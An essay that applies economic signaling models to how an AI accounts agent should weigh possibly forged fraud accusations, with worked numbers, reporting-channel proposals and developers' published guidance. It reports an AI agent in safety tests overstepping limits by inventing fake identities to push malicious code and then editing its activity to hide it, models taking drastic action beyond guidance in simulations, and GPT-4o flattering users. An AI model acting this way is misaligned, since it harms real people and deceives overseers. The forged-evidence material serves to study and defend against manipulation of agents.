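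Where tips are anonymous and free, the success rate can be lower still. Casey and Niblett cite Australia's welfare agency, which reviewed more than 43,000 cases in 2010 in response to anonymous, unpaid tips. It reduced payments in 7,954 of them, or about 18%. The agency could tolerate this rate because reviewing a payment is a small step. An agent that had to choose between suspending the finance chief and doing nothing could not rely on tips with that success rate.

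### When a name costs the honest reporter more

Requiring a name can backfire, because retaliation falls mainly on people who tell the truth. A finance chief who stole money has a strong reason to silence or discredit the person who noticed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, 43% to 57% suffered career harm, and four received death threats. Only 13% had reported anonymously. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the rates may differ for ordinary employees.

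Suppose an honest reporter who gives a name has a 60% chance of losing a job worth 15. This adds an expected loss of 9 to cG. The reporter's net gain, after subtracting the effort of writing and the risk of wrongful punishment, falls from 9.5 to 0.5. If the job is worth 17, the net gain is negative and the reporter stays silent.

Giving a name may add much less to cF. A rival who wants the finance chief's position may have allies among the managers who would otherwise retaliate. A rival can also sign the dossier with an innocent colleague's name, which adds nothing to cF and exposes that colleague to both the retaliation and the penalty. In these cases, requiring a name raises the cost of an honest report more than the cost of a forged one, which makes the separation condition harder to meet.

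In Casey and Niblett's model, retaliation has one perverse benefit. When the reward is 10%, the $250,000 cost of reporting deters people who have only a rumor. If anonymity cut that cost to zero, they would report for any reward. A cost imposed only when a case fails can also deter them, without punishing people who are right. If reporting were free and a failed case cost $500,000, people with only a rumor would still be deterred at any reward up to 22.5%. Casey and Niblett suggest that lawsuits could perhaps offer anonymity and still screen claims.

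### Sealed names, protection and rewards

An accuser can give their name to someone who can punish a lie, while keeping the name from the accused. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act files the complaint under seal, and the government investigates before the case becomes public. The former cyclist Floyd Landis sued Lance Armstrong under the act in 2010, alleging that Armstrong's team had defrauded its sponsor, the US Postal Service, by hiding its doping. The suit stayed sealed until the Department of Justice joined it in 2013.

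A seal hides the reporter's name only for a time, and the accused may guess it much sooner. If only three people could see the finance chief's transfers, the chief has only three people to suspect. Whoever promised to keep the name secret may also break that promise. Casey and Niblett recount how the Chinese Football Association offered amnesty and anonymity to referees who admitted fixing matches. The referee Gong Jianping came forward, and the association had him arrested. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he died eighteen months later.

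Legal protection against retaliation lowers cG directly, but it can't cover every form of retaliation. Buccirossi and colleagues point out that an employer can slow a whistleblower's promotion, or other firms in the industry can quietly decline to hire them. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), investigators substantiated 16% of retaliation complaints, compared with a median of 44% for all reports. Many of the unsubstantiated retaliation complaints may have been true.

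Rewards can compensate honest reporters for the retaliation that remains. Suppose each confirmed report earns a reward of 10, and investigators confirm 80% of genuine cases and 5% of staged ones. The reward then adds 8 to an honest reporter's expected gain and only 0.5 to a forger's, so the penalty needed to keep forgers out rises from about 20 to about 21. The reporter with a job worth 17, who would have stayed silent without the reward, now expects a net gain of about 7. These results depend on accurate investigations. If investigators confirmed half of the staged cases, the reward would add 5 to the forger's expected gain, and the penalty would have to rise to about 36.

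Beri and Baker recommend rewards, protection and anonymous reporting for a future office that would receive tips about AI companies. At least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have moral motives. Money played a part in 27% of cases, though rewards were rarely available. For people with moral motives, reducing the danger of reporting may matter more than increasing the reward. Casey and Niblett note that someone who wants revenge on an employer, unlike someone with moral concerns, may be satisfied whether or not the accusation is true.

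### What an AI agent would need

An AI agent can't fine, dismiss or prosecute anybody, so a penalty can make a report more credible to it only if it has good reason to think that somebody else would punish the reporter for lying. No study described here has tested penalties with AI agents, so the following requirements come from applying the models to them.

The agent first needs to know that a real, reachable person has accepted responsibility for the report. A name typed into an email is not enough. Ash, for example, believed a researcher who was posing as its owner. A company could have employees report through its existing login system, but if managers can read the agent's files, the accused may learn the reporter's name. It would be safer for an outside lawyer or ombudsman to check the reporter's identity and tell the agent only that a real employee has accepted responsibility. Beri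 and Baker similarly suggest that whistleblowers could send anonymous tips with a lawyer's help.

A sworn statement adds a legal penalty for lying and burdens an honest reporter very little. Most US whistleblower programs require people to submit information under penalty of perjury, according to Buccirossi and colleagues, and fabricated reports do not seem to have been a major problem for them. A statement addressed only to software might carry no such penalty, so the reporter should swear it before an authority that can prosecute. The agent should then ask that authority whether it has the statement, because a forger can produce a convincing image of a signed oath.

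An anonymous reporter can put up a deposit, which the holder can keep if the accusation turns out to be a lie. The deposit has to be as large as the penalty it replaces, which is about 20 if investigations catch 30% of forgers. A warehouse worker may not have that much, even though the expected loss is only 0.4. If investigations caught 90% of forgers, a deposit of 6.6 would be enough. A trade union or law firm could also examine the evidence and lend the money, which would give it a reason of its own to turn away weak cases.

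A neutral party has to hold the deposit. Casey and Niblett considered a deposit, or bond, for tips to the SEC and noted that it could tempt the regulator to keep the money instead of pursuing good tips. A company investigating its own finance chief would have an even stronger reason to call the report false.

All of these arrangements depend on an institution that investigates after the agent has acted. If the agent blocks a payment and nobody looks into why, a forger has no chance of being caught, so no penalty is large enough to deter forgery. The institution also has to be independent of the accused, and it can only deter potential forgers who know it exists.

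Penalties will not deter some forgers, who may live abroad, have nothing to lose or be evaluators. Evaluators can invent the employee, the oath and the deposit along with the rest of the case. Even if penalties deter everyone else, the agent can act only if the undeterred make up at most a quarter of all forgers, the same limit that applied earlier to evaluators who always send a dossier. In ordinary work, their share might stay within that limit if the agent accepts reports only from verified employees.

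## When several reports agree

Two people who report the same fraud can be much more convincing than one, even if neither put much effort into the report. Suppose two clerks could have seen the finance chief's payments. Each reports fraud with probability 0.3 if it is real, since many witnesses stay silent, and 0.1 if it is not. A report from the first clerk triples the odds, which raises the probability of fraud from the prior of 0.5 to 0.75, just below the agent's threshold of 0.8. If the second clerk decides independently, a second report triples the odds again and raises the probability to 0.9, so the agent should act.

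This gain disappears if one forger wrote both reports. A rival who has spent 0.1 on a dossier in one clerk's name can spend another 0.1 on one in the other's name, which is trivial next to a prize of 6. If every forger did so, a second report would accompany every false accusation but only 30% of true ones, and its arrival would lower the probability of fraud from 0.75 to 0.47. If a share d of forgers add a second report, then

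odds after two reports = 3 × 0.3 / (d + 0.1 × (1 − d))

The agent needs odds of four to one, so it should stop acting on pairs of reports once d exceeds about 0.14. If d exceeds 0.22, two reports are less convincing than one.

Honest reporters aren't always independent. Two clerks who heard the story from the same colleague, or who asked the same language model to look through the same ledger, may be repeating the same mistake.

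### Why a true victim expects others to come forward

In most signaling models, honest and dishonest senders differ in what a signal costs them or what they gain from it. Lee and Suen's *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (2018) removes both differences. They had sexual misconduct in mind, which often leaves no physical evidence. In each of the model's two periods, a guilty accused person harms somebody with probability p, and an innocent one makes an enemy with probability q. Victims and enemies both gain 1 if the authorities arrest the accused, and reporting costs each of them some amount between 0 and 1.

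The only difference is that p is larger than q, because offenders tend to repeat their offenses while grudges are more isolated. A victim therefore has more reason than a false accuser to expect someone else to have a similar story.

Suppose the authorities make an arrest only after two reports. The first person to report suffers the harm of doing so and gains nothing unless another accuser follows. People therefore have a reason to wait, since they can join in later, when success is certain. But a first report also prompts anyone who was holding back to come forward, and this matters most to people who think such a person exists. Lee and Suen call this the encouragement effect and show that it makes victims more willing than false accusers to report first. With p at 0.3, q at 0.1, and gains and losses in the next period counting for 80% as much as immediate ones, about 22% of victims report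 at once, compared with 8% of false accusers.

The table applies these numbers to an agent with a threshold of 0.8, assuming one accused person in four is guilty. The middle column shows how many times as likely each pattern of reports is when the accused is guilty as when they are innocent.

| Reports received | Times as likely if guilty | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt report | 7 | 0.71 |
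| Two prompt reports | 24 | 0.89 |
| One prompt report, then an older complaint | 20 | 0.87 |
| Two reports, if everyone always reported at once | 9 | 0.75 |

Two reports would not be enough if everyone always reported at once. They are enough here because victims are more willing to go first.

The third row covers people who reported only after somebody else had. False accusers wait more often than victims do, so a delayed report is weaker evidence. In this example the difference is tiny, and the agent should still act. But when victims and enemies are both very common, a prompt report followed by a delayed one can be less convincing than a prompt report alone.

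If one report were enough for an arrest, the encouragement effect would vanish. Victims would be more inclined than false accusers to leave reporting to someone else, so they would report right away less often. Requiring a second report can therefore make the first one more informative.

An embezzler who cheats one supplier may well cheat others, so the accounts agent could benefit from the same effect. But accusers need to learn of each other's reports. In Lee and Suen's model, fewer victims report first when some reports go unseen by other accusers, so an agent that keeps every accusation confidential would also weaken the effect. The model also assumes that a false accuser can't invent a second one, but a rival could do so with another email account and would then be more certain of support than any victim.

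### Holding reports until they match

An information escrow is meant to spare people the risk of being the first to report. It stores each report and passes it on only when another report names the same person. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, offered this option at eight universities by 2017.

Storing a report has almost no consequences for the reporter, and the serious ones begin only after a match. In Lee and Suen's analysis, every victim and every false accuser therefore stores a report immediately. The two groups no longer differ in their willingness to go first, which puts the agent in the bottom row of the table. At a probability of 0.75, it ignores the matched reports, so victims have no reason to store any.

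An escrow works better if guilt is more common. If one accused person in three were guilty, a matched pair of reports would raise the probability of guilt to 0.82. The agent would then act against every guilty person with two victims, up from 40% without the escrow, and against every innocent person with two enemies, up from 16%.

Pei and Strulovici (2020) make a similar objection in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*. An escrow that keeps reports secret until two people accuse the same person protects honest witnesses from retaliation, but it protects false accusers just as well. It also does nothing for the only witness to a fraud, and a single forger with two accounts can trigger the release of the reports.

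### Offenders who plan around the rule

In Lee and Suen's main model, the accused is passive. In Pei and Strulovici's model, a potential offender decides how many offenses to commit, each in front of a different witness. A judge convicts if it is likely enough that the person committed at least one offense, and conviction carries a severe punishment.

In equilibrium, the judge convicts only if both witnesses make an accusation, so an offender can avoid most of the danger by offending in front of only one. A witness who sees an offense therefore infers that the other witness probably saw nothing and won't support the accusation. Since a failed accusation invites retaliation, the witness is less willing to speak. A witness who saw nothing but bears a grudge has more reason to expect support. As the punishment grows, true and false accusations become almost equally common, so the judge learns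 almost nothing from them. The chance of an offense rises toward the judge's standard of proof, so if that standard were 0.8, about 80% of potential offenders would offend.

This reverses the assumption that makes reports credible in Lee and Suen's model, where one offense makes another more likely. Lee and Suen also extend their model to let offenders choose whether to offend. The offender always takes the first opportunity, because a single report can't lead to an arrest, but takes the second only if it is tempting enough. Victims still report first more often than false accusers. Lee and Suen's model is probably a better fit for an impulsive offender, and Pei and Strulovici's for a finance chief who plans each theft around who might see it.

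Judging each charge separately solves the problem in Pei and Strulovici's model, because the offender then has no reason to limit the number of witnesses, and reports become informative again. Suppose the accounts agent puts the probability of fraud at 0.6 for each of two unrelated payments. The probability that at least one was fraudulent is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but the agent would still hold back because neither charge reaches the threshold separately. This rule can be hard to follow, because sometimes a person who is almost certainly guilty of something is spared. It isn't needed when both clerks saw the same payment, since their reports then concern a single charge.

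Retaliation also affects how the agent should interpret silence. Lee and Suen contrast their work with a model by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, in which a single observer may report misconduct but risks retaliation from the accused for doing so. According to Pei and Strulovici, the accused in that model does best by threatening the harshest possible retaliation for a report that makes conviction more likely, and no retaliation for silence.

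In the example of the two clerks, silence from the second would normally lower the probability of fraud from 0.75 to 0.70. But if the finance chief's threats cut an honest clerk's chance of reporting from 0.3 to 0.1 and didn't deter forgers, neither a report nor silence from the second clerk would change the agent's estimate.

### Invented witnesses

Forgers used to need accomplices or a lot of time to fabricate several convincing witnesses. In July 2026, an AI agent fabricated several without being asked, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and most came from one agent's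 sustained effort.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that one account submitted the code and a second, posing as an independent developer, publicly endorsed it. When somebody challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

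AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, and AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The target was also a person reviewing code, not an AI agent judging an accusation. We can't tell from one failed attempt how often invented witnesses succeed, but a forger with a similar system would no longer need to recruit anyone.

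Zain Javed of the security firm Citation Cyber told Mitchell that businesses should slow down when support arrives at the same time as a request. The calculation with the two clerks supports this advice if forgers often add a second report. But honest reports also arrive close together, because the first encourages others, so an agent that distrusted every cluster would reject reports from many real victims. The agent would do better to check whether the second reporter adds something the first could not have known, such as a payment from another department that the agent can look up.

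### What makes independence expensive to fake

Requiring more witnesses raises a forger's costs but not the cost to each honest reporter. Suppose a convincing false employee costs 2 to create and each dossier costs 0.1. A forger who needs three false employees, each with a dossier, spends 6.3, which is more than the prize of 6, while three honest employees spend only 0.1 each. If false identities cost nothing, the agent would have to ask for 60 dossiers to have the same effect. Requiring several witnesses also shuts out an honest reporter who was the only witness.

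A long account history is one thing that could make an identity hard for a forger to obtain. An honest employee already has years of ordinary messages, whereas a forger has to start early, steal an account or buy one. This protection weakens if forgers can reuse accounts. In the AISI tests, one agent left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. If a three-year-old account is used in a hundred forgeries, it adds little to the time or money each one takes.

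Identity checks can establish that three reports came from three real people, but those people may still be working together. A rival could pass the checks by recruiting two friends, though the rival would then have to trust both of them to keep the secret, a risk that invented witnesses don't pose.

An AI agent that sees only one conversation can rarely check any of this. It sees names and text, but not when somebody created the accounts or whether all the messages came from the same computer. It also can't tell whether the same sender has tried the story on a hundred other copies of the agent. If someone pastes three signed statements into a chat, the agent should treat them as one report. A company could run a service that counts how many verified employees have reported the same payment and gives the agent the total. As with a bank's records, this helps only if the forger can't alter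 the total.

### Hearing the accused

The finance chief has the strongest reason to point out what is wrong with a forged dossier, but a guilty chief has just as strong a reason to lie. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models a decision-maker who hears from two people with opposite interests. Both know the facts, and a lie costs more the further it is from the truth.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, use this model to study when hearing from a second side helps. In one of their examples, a number x is positive when intervention is right, and could measure how strongly the facts support intervening. The reporter's payoff from an intervention is x + 1, so the reporter wants one even in some cases where it is wrong. The accused is equally biased against intervention. If either of them misstates x, their payoff falls by the square of the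 error.

Suppose the agent hears only from the reporter, and x is −0.39. An intervention is worth 0.61 to the reporter, which equals the cost of claiming that x is +0.39 (0.78², or 0.61). In the equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari use for comparison, every reporter with a case between −0.39 and +0.39 therefore claims +0.39. The agent intervenes in all of these cases and is wrong whenever x is negative.

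If the accused can reply, both sides tell the truth outside that range, because a lie large enough to change the decision would do the liar more harm than good. Inside the range, each side sometimes lies, and the agent does best to believe whichever side makes the more extreme claim. Compared with when the accused can't reply, the agent misses some cases where it should have intervened, but it intervenes wrongly less often and does better overall. Extreme claims bunched together in Kartik's model, but Vaccari assumes senders can always make a more extreme claim.

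Hearing a second side reliably helps when that side faces a high enough cost of lying. As that cost rises, the mistakes the second side introduces disappear, while its presence still restrains the reporter. If lying is free for both sides, the agent can at best learn that the case is one on which they disagree. Even when lying is costly, an agent that is skeptical enough of a single reporter can sometimes do better than one that hears both sides. Vaccari also shows that an agent's own investigation, if accurate enough, is better than hearing two interested parties.

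The accounts agent should therefore ask the finance chief for an explanation it can check, such as the date of the board meeting that approved a payment. A chief who lies then runs a real risk of being caught, unless the chief can also alter the minutes. Asking is especially useful when a rival has sent genuine records but left out the one that explains them, because an innocent chief will want to supply the missing record.

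Asking also warns a guilty finance chief, who may destroy records or work out who made the report. The agent can reduce this danger by securing copies of the records first and asking about several payments at once, without mentioning an accusation. It also has to be sure that the reply really comes from the finance chief.

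## Limiting what a report can make the AI do

Signed records and penalties deter forgers by raising the cost of forgery, cF. A developer can also lower the forger's stake, BF, by restricting what the agent does when it believes a report.

Suppose the accounts agent may no longer contact anyone outside the company. If it receives a dossier about the finance chief, it can at most send a note to a human reviewer. The note is worth 5 to an honest reporter, half as much as outside contact, but only 0.8 to a forger. Passing on a genuine case gains 2, and passing on a staged one loses 1.

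A handwritten dossier, which costs 1, now deters the forger and still leaves the honest reporter a net gain of 4. A machine-written dossier, which costs 0.1, does not deter the forger. But the action threshold has fallen to 1 / (2 + 1), or one third, which is below the prior of 0.5, so the agent can forward every dossier and gain 0.5 on average. The table compares the two responses for the same 2,400 possible reporters.

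| | Outside contact, written by hand | Outside contact, written with AI | Note to reviewer, written by hand | Note to reviewer, written with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases acted on | 200 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Staged cases acted on | 50 | 5 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Agent's total gain | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

These results depend on the restriction hurting forgers more than honest reporters, which depends on the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer upholds half of the genuine cases and one in twenty staged cases, and takes the same action the agent would have taken in each case it upholds. The honest reporter's stake is then half of 10, or 5, and the agent's gain is half of 4, or 2. The forger gets 6 / 20 = 0.3 from the chance of fooling the reviewer, and perhaps another 0.5 from seeing the finance chief questioned. The loss from a staged case is 16 / 20 = 0.8, plus 0.2 for an innocent person's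 embarrassment.

With these numbers, forgers would start sending handwritten dossiers if they could fool the reviewer more than one time in twelve. If they could fool the reviewer more than about one time in nine, passing on every machine-written dossier would do more harm than good. A reviewer who reads only what the agent has read, and has no time to check it, might be fooled more often than that.

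### Overloaded reviewers and guilty ones

With AI help, the reviewer receives 2,400 notes instead of 1,200, and half of them are false. If the reviewer has time for 600, the share of genuine notes that get read falls from a half to a quarter. Forgers would begin to drop out only if the reviewer read fewer than one note in eight, because a forged note would then be worth less than the 0.1 it costs. If reading each note also took time worth 0.5, the gain from a genuine case would fall to 1.5, the loss from a staged one would rise to 1.5, and the agent would only break even by passing everything on. *AIs as Whistleblowers* also predicts that poorly calibrated systems could bury real reports under false ones.

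The reviewer may be the wrongdoer or answer to the wrongdoer. Suppose the finance chief controls the review in one genuine case in four, and a warning then lets the chief destroy records, at a loss of 4. The average gain from passing on a genuine case falls from 2 to 0.5, and the threshold rises to 0.67. The agent should then hold back machine-written dossiers again. A company can avoid much of this problem by naming a second reviewer, such as the head of the audit committee, for accusations against senior finance staff.

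### Why it can pay to underreact

An agent can also react less strongly to evidence than the evidence seems to deserve. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why this can lead to better decisions. In their model, a decision-maker sees a number x and chooses a response y = βx + β₀, where β measures how sensitive the response is to x. The number reflects both what the decision-maker wants to know and how much people have gamed it. People game it more when β is higher, and some are better at gaming than others. For the accounts agent, x could be how serious a fraud appears from a report, and y how strongly the agent responds.

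In their simplest example, true values and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The average squared error, once β₀ is set as well as possible, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is from responding to gaming. A naive agent, which expects no gaming, sets β at 1 and has an error of 1, no better than ignoring the evidence. If it kept adjusting its rule to the reports it received, it would settle at a β of about 0.68 and an error of 0.32. The best rule has a β of 0.59 and an error of 0.29.

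Reducing β slightly from 0.68 does almost no harm at first, because 0.68 was already the best response to the reports arriving at that point. It also makes gaming less worthwhile, so the reports become more accurate. The lower figure is hard to stick to, because once people game less, the agent would do better to trust their reports more and raise β to 0.74, and the gaming would return. The same temptation arises in the accounts example when a developer fixes the response rate just below cF/BF to keep forgers out.

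Frankel and Kartik's result comes from people differing in their ability to game the decision. If everyone exaggerated equally, the decision-maker could subtract the exaggeration. The paper also suggests that the decision-maker should reduce its sensitivity most to the evidence that is easiest to manipulate. An accounts agent that followed this advice would give a well-written narrative much less weight than a payment it had looked up at the bank.

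### Tests designed for falsified evidence

The accounts agent's choice is often closer to yes or no. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how to design a pass-or-fail test when the people taking it can cheat, as carmakers did with devices that reduced emissions only during testing. The decision-maker wants to approve cases with a value above zero. The sender always wants approval, which is worth 1, and can spend resources to make a case look stronger.

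In one of their examples, true values are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and raising the apparent value by d costs k × d / (1 + d). The table shows the results of the best test as the cost of cheating falls (lower k).

| Cost of cheating (k) | Apparent value needed for the best chance of approval | Good cases approved | Cases just below zero approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
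| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | No test helps | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the test requires an apparent value of 1, although any value above zero deserves approval. Making a case worth 0.5 look like 1 costs the sender 0.67, which is less than approval is worth. For a case worth −0.1, the cost would be 1.05, which is more than approval is worth. Only senders with good cases therefore inflate them. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to rely on it.

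When cheating costs less, even the strictest standard doesn't deter everyone. At a k of 1.3, a sender with a case just below zero could make it look like a 2 at a cost of 0.87. The test removes the incentive to cheat by giving such a case a 13% chance of approval as it stands.

The first part of this design is a poor fit for accusations because a developer would not want honest employees to exaggerate. The second part is more useful, because people have less reason to exaggerate a weak report if it can still lead to a quiet check. An agent that ignored everything short of overwhelming proof would encourage people with weak evidence to fabricate stronger evidence.

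The designer has to commit only to the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that also committing to how the decision-maker will use the result adds nothing. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise finds that in several standard settings a third party can make the final decision freely. An agent could therefore apply a fixed test to every report and leave a human reviewer free to decide what to do with the result.

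### A published policy as a commitment

People find it hard to keep ignoring evidence that looks convincing. An AI developer, however, can train a model to follow a policy on such evidence, publish the policy, and run the same model in thousands of companies. An agent in the accounts department shouldn't reconsider the policy whenever a moving story arrives. A potential forger can read the policy and learn in advance what a dossier will achieve.

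Competition can undermine this kind of commitment. Frankel and Kartik expect that a large search engine could commit to underusing its data but that many competing colleges could not, because a college that underused test scores would lose good students to the others. For the same reason, the employers in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model can't commit. A developer has more freedom because it isn't competing for the people who send reports. But a forger who can choose between two companies' agents will approach the more trusting one, so one developer's restraint may only move forgeries to another developer's agent.

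Training is also an imperfect way to commit a model to a policy. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models comply with their developers' published specifications, notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification prohibited this. If a policy rules out outside contact but the model breaks it in 2% of cases, that chance of contact is still worth 0.12 on average to a forger, slightly more than a machine-written dossier costs. Forgers can also search for wording that makes the model break the policy.

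Outsiders need a way to check how well a model follows its policy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure this for its own models. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly report results for every behavior in their specifications, including serious violations after release. Such reports would make a commitment more believable, though a detailed account of the failures could also help forgers.

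### What developers tell their models

OpenAI (2025) bars its models from whistleblowing on their own initiative. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that a model must not take on the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". The rule is root-level, so neither the companies that build on the models nor their users can override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention the rule among the changes listed for an August 2026 update.

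The rule still seems to allow the reviewer's note. It prohibits goals that don't follow from the model's instructions, so a company could presumably instruct its accounts agent to report suspicious payments to a named reviewer. Under the spec, models should also work within an agreed scope and prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

Several other passages would make a forger's work harder. Documents and tool results have authority to give instructions only if someone with authority grants it. A model shouldn't let a moral appeal, such as a claim that thousands will die unless it acts, change how it interprets its higher-level rules. It should also assume, as in the running example, that its actions have real effects even when it is probably in a simulation.

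OpenAI makes some reports itself. It monitors use automatically, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if the case involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Embezzlement of $35,000 would be unlikely to qualify.

Anthropic's guidance also favors restraint but explains it differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take more drastic steps, partly because the evidence may be staged. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, except where mistakes are very harmful, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". The last reason is close to the economists' case for commitment, and all three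 apply to accusations of fraud.

A forger can still gain something under either approach. Declining a task is also an intervention, and some forgers would be satisfied with it. A competitor might plant evidence that a supplier is corrupt so that the agent refuses to pay the supplier's invoices. A refusal is easier to reverse than an email to a regulator, as long as the agent says openly what it has refused to do and why. Raising a concern with the user has a different weakness, since the user may be the thief.

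In simulations, models from both companies have sometimes gone beyond this guidance. A forger deciding whether to write a dossier will care more about this behavior than about the published guidance.

### Two proposals for reporting channels

*AIs as Whistleblowers* recommends that AI companies give their internal AI systems official reporting channels and train the systems to use them. It includes draft text for a model specification, under which a system would consider several things before reporting: how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether a human employee might know something it doesn't, and whether it can investigate without alerting the suspect.

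In one of the essay's examples, an AI monitor notices that somebody has changed a safety test to skip three cases. It checks the change first and finds that two senior engineers approved it, that the old cases gave unreliable results, and that better ones have replaced them, so it files no report. In another example, an AI system finds signs that its own user has been hiding a failed safety test. It continues with the user's legitimate work and records the evidence in a workspace that reviewers and monitoring systems can see but the user can't.

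Such a workspace protects the investigation, but a misaligned system could use it for its own schemes. The essay also concedes that people could fabricate evidence or use the channel to damage a colleague's career. It proposes measuring how reliable the reports are and, until that is known, doing as little as possible based on them. This keeps BF low at first and would let it rise only as the system proved harder to fool.

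*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of reporting: the company's compliance office, an independent auditor and a regulator. A report must start with the compliance office unless the matter is urgent, and it can move up if that office fails to act in time. It counts as whistleblowing only if it makes a serious allegation, comes from an agent with authorized access to the information, uses an approved channel, and is coherent and consistent with the most reliable evidence. Investigators see a pseudonym, and a protected log records everyone who looks up the reporter's identity. Confidential disclosures that bypass the approved channels can lead to sanctions.

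The running example suggests that a ladder could work because its first level produces the evidence that the higher levels need. A note to the reviewer is justified if a report has at least a one-in-three chance of being genuine, but outside contact requires an 80% chance. If the reviewer upholds half of the genuine cases and 5% of the staged ones, an upheld report is about 91% likely to be genuine, even if every possible forger sends a report.

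The screening would not stop a competent forger, who can use a language model to make a story coherent. The exception for urgent cases is a more serious weakness. A forger who wants a regulator involved only has to add that the finance chief will wire the money abroad tonight, so an urgent report needs at least one fact that the agent can check quickly with the bank. The proposal also covers only wrongdoing by the organization that makes or deploys the agent, which makes it narrower than the accounts example. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about the agent's users as a question of confidentiality, and argue for very strong privacy in the home.

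### Real victims and the case against caution

Restricting what the agent can do means some real frauds will continue even though it had good evidence of them. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that in some contexts an agent has a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organizations behind it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* adds that as AI systems take over research work, employees may no longer understand the work well enough to notice misconduct. If the AI system doesn't report the misconduct, perhaps nobody will.

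The numbers only partly support this objection. Where the only evidence is a machine-written dossier, an agent that could contact the authorities should act on 20 of the 1,200 real frauds, because it can't tell genuine dossiers from forged ones. A reviewer who had time to read every note and upheld half of the genuine ones would stop 600 frauds, so in these cases the restriction protects more victims than the wider power would.

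The objection is much stronger when the evidence is hard to forge. If every honest reporter could point to a bank record that no one could forge, outside contact would stop all 1,200 frauds and gain 4,800, twice as much as notes to the reviewer. The difference would be larger if the reviewer worked for the thief, but it might be smaller in practice, since a reviewer would probably uphold more cases that rest on bank records.

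One reply is that an honest reporter doesn't depend on the agent. An employee with a dossier can take it to a regulator, and the agent can explain how to do so and help organize the documents. The agent risks little by helping, even if the dossier is false, because the employee has to persuade the regulator and can be punished for lying. This reply doesn't apply when the agent finds the evidence itself, as in the test with the drug company's files, and no employee knows about it.

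Another concern is what governments would do with an AI system that can report people. An article published by O'Reilly compares this ability to a back door in encrypted software, and describes a scenario in which authorities require any model that can notify them of illegal activity to do so. It notes that a judge had already ordered OpenAI to preserve all its chats for a lawsuit. People might then stop confiding in AI systems, including employees who wanted advice about a fraud they had seen. This is a prediction about politics, and a narrow reporting channel inside a company would be less open to such demands than a general practice of emailing the police.

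The hardest case is one in which the agent has a confirmed bank record, the compliance office works for the thief, and the agent has no approved way to reach anyone else. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open whether the agent should then contact an outsider. A company could make such cases rarer by naming an outside auditor in advance for the agent to contact, and requiring the auditor to check the records quietly before doing anything else. A forger would gain little from such a check, and the agent would not have to decide for itself whom to tell.
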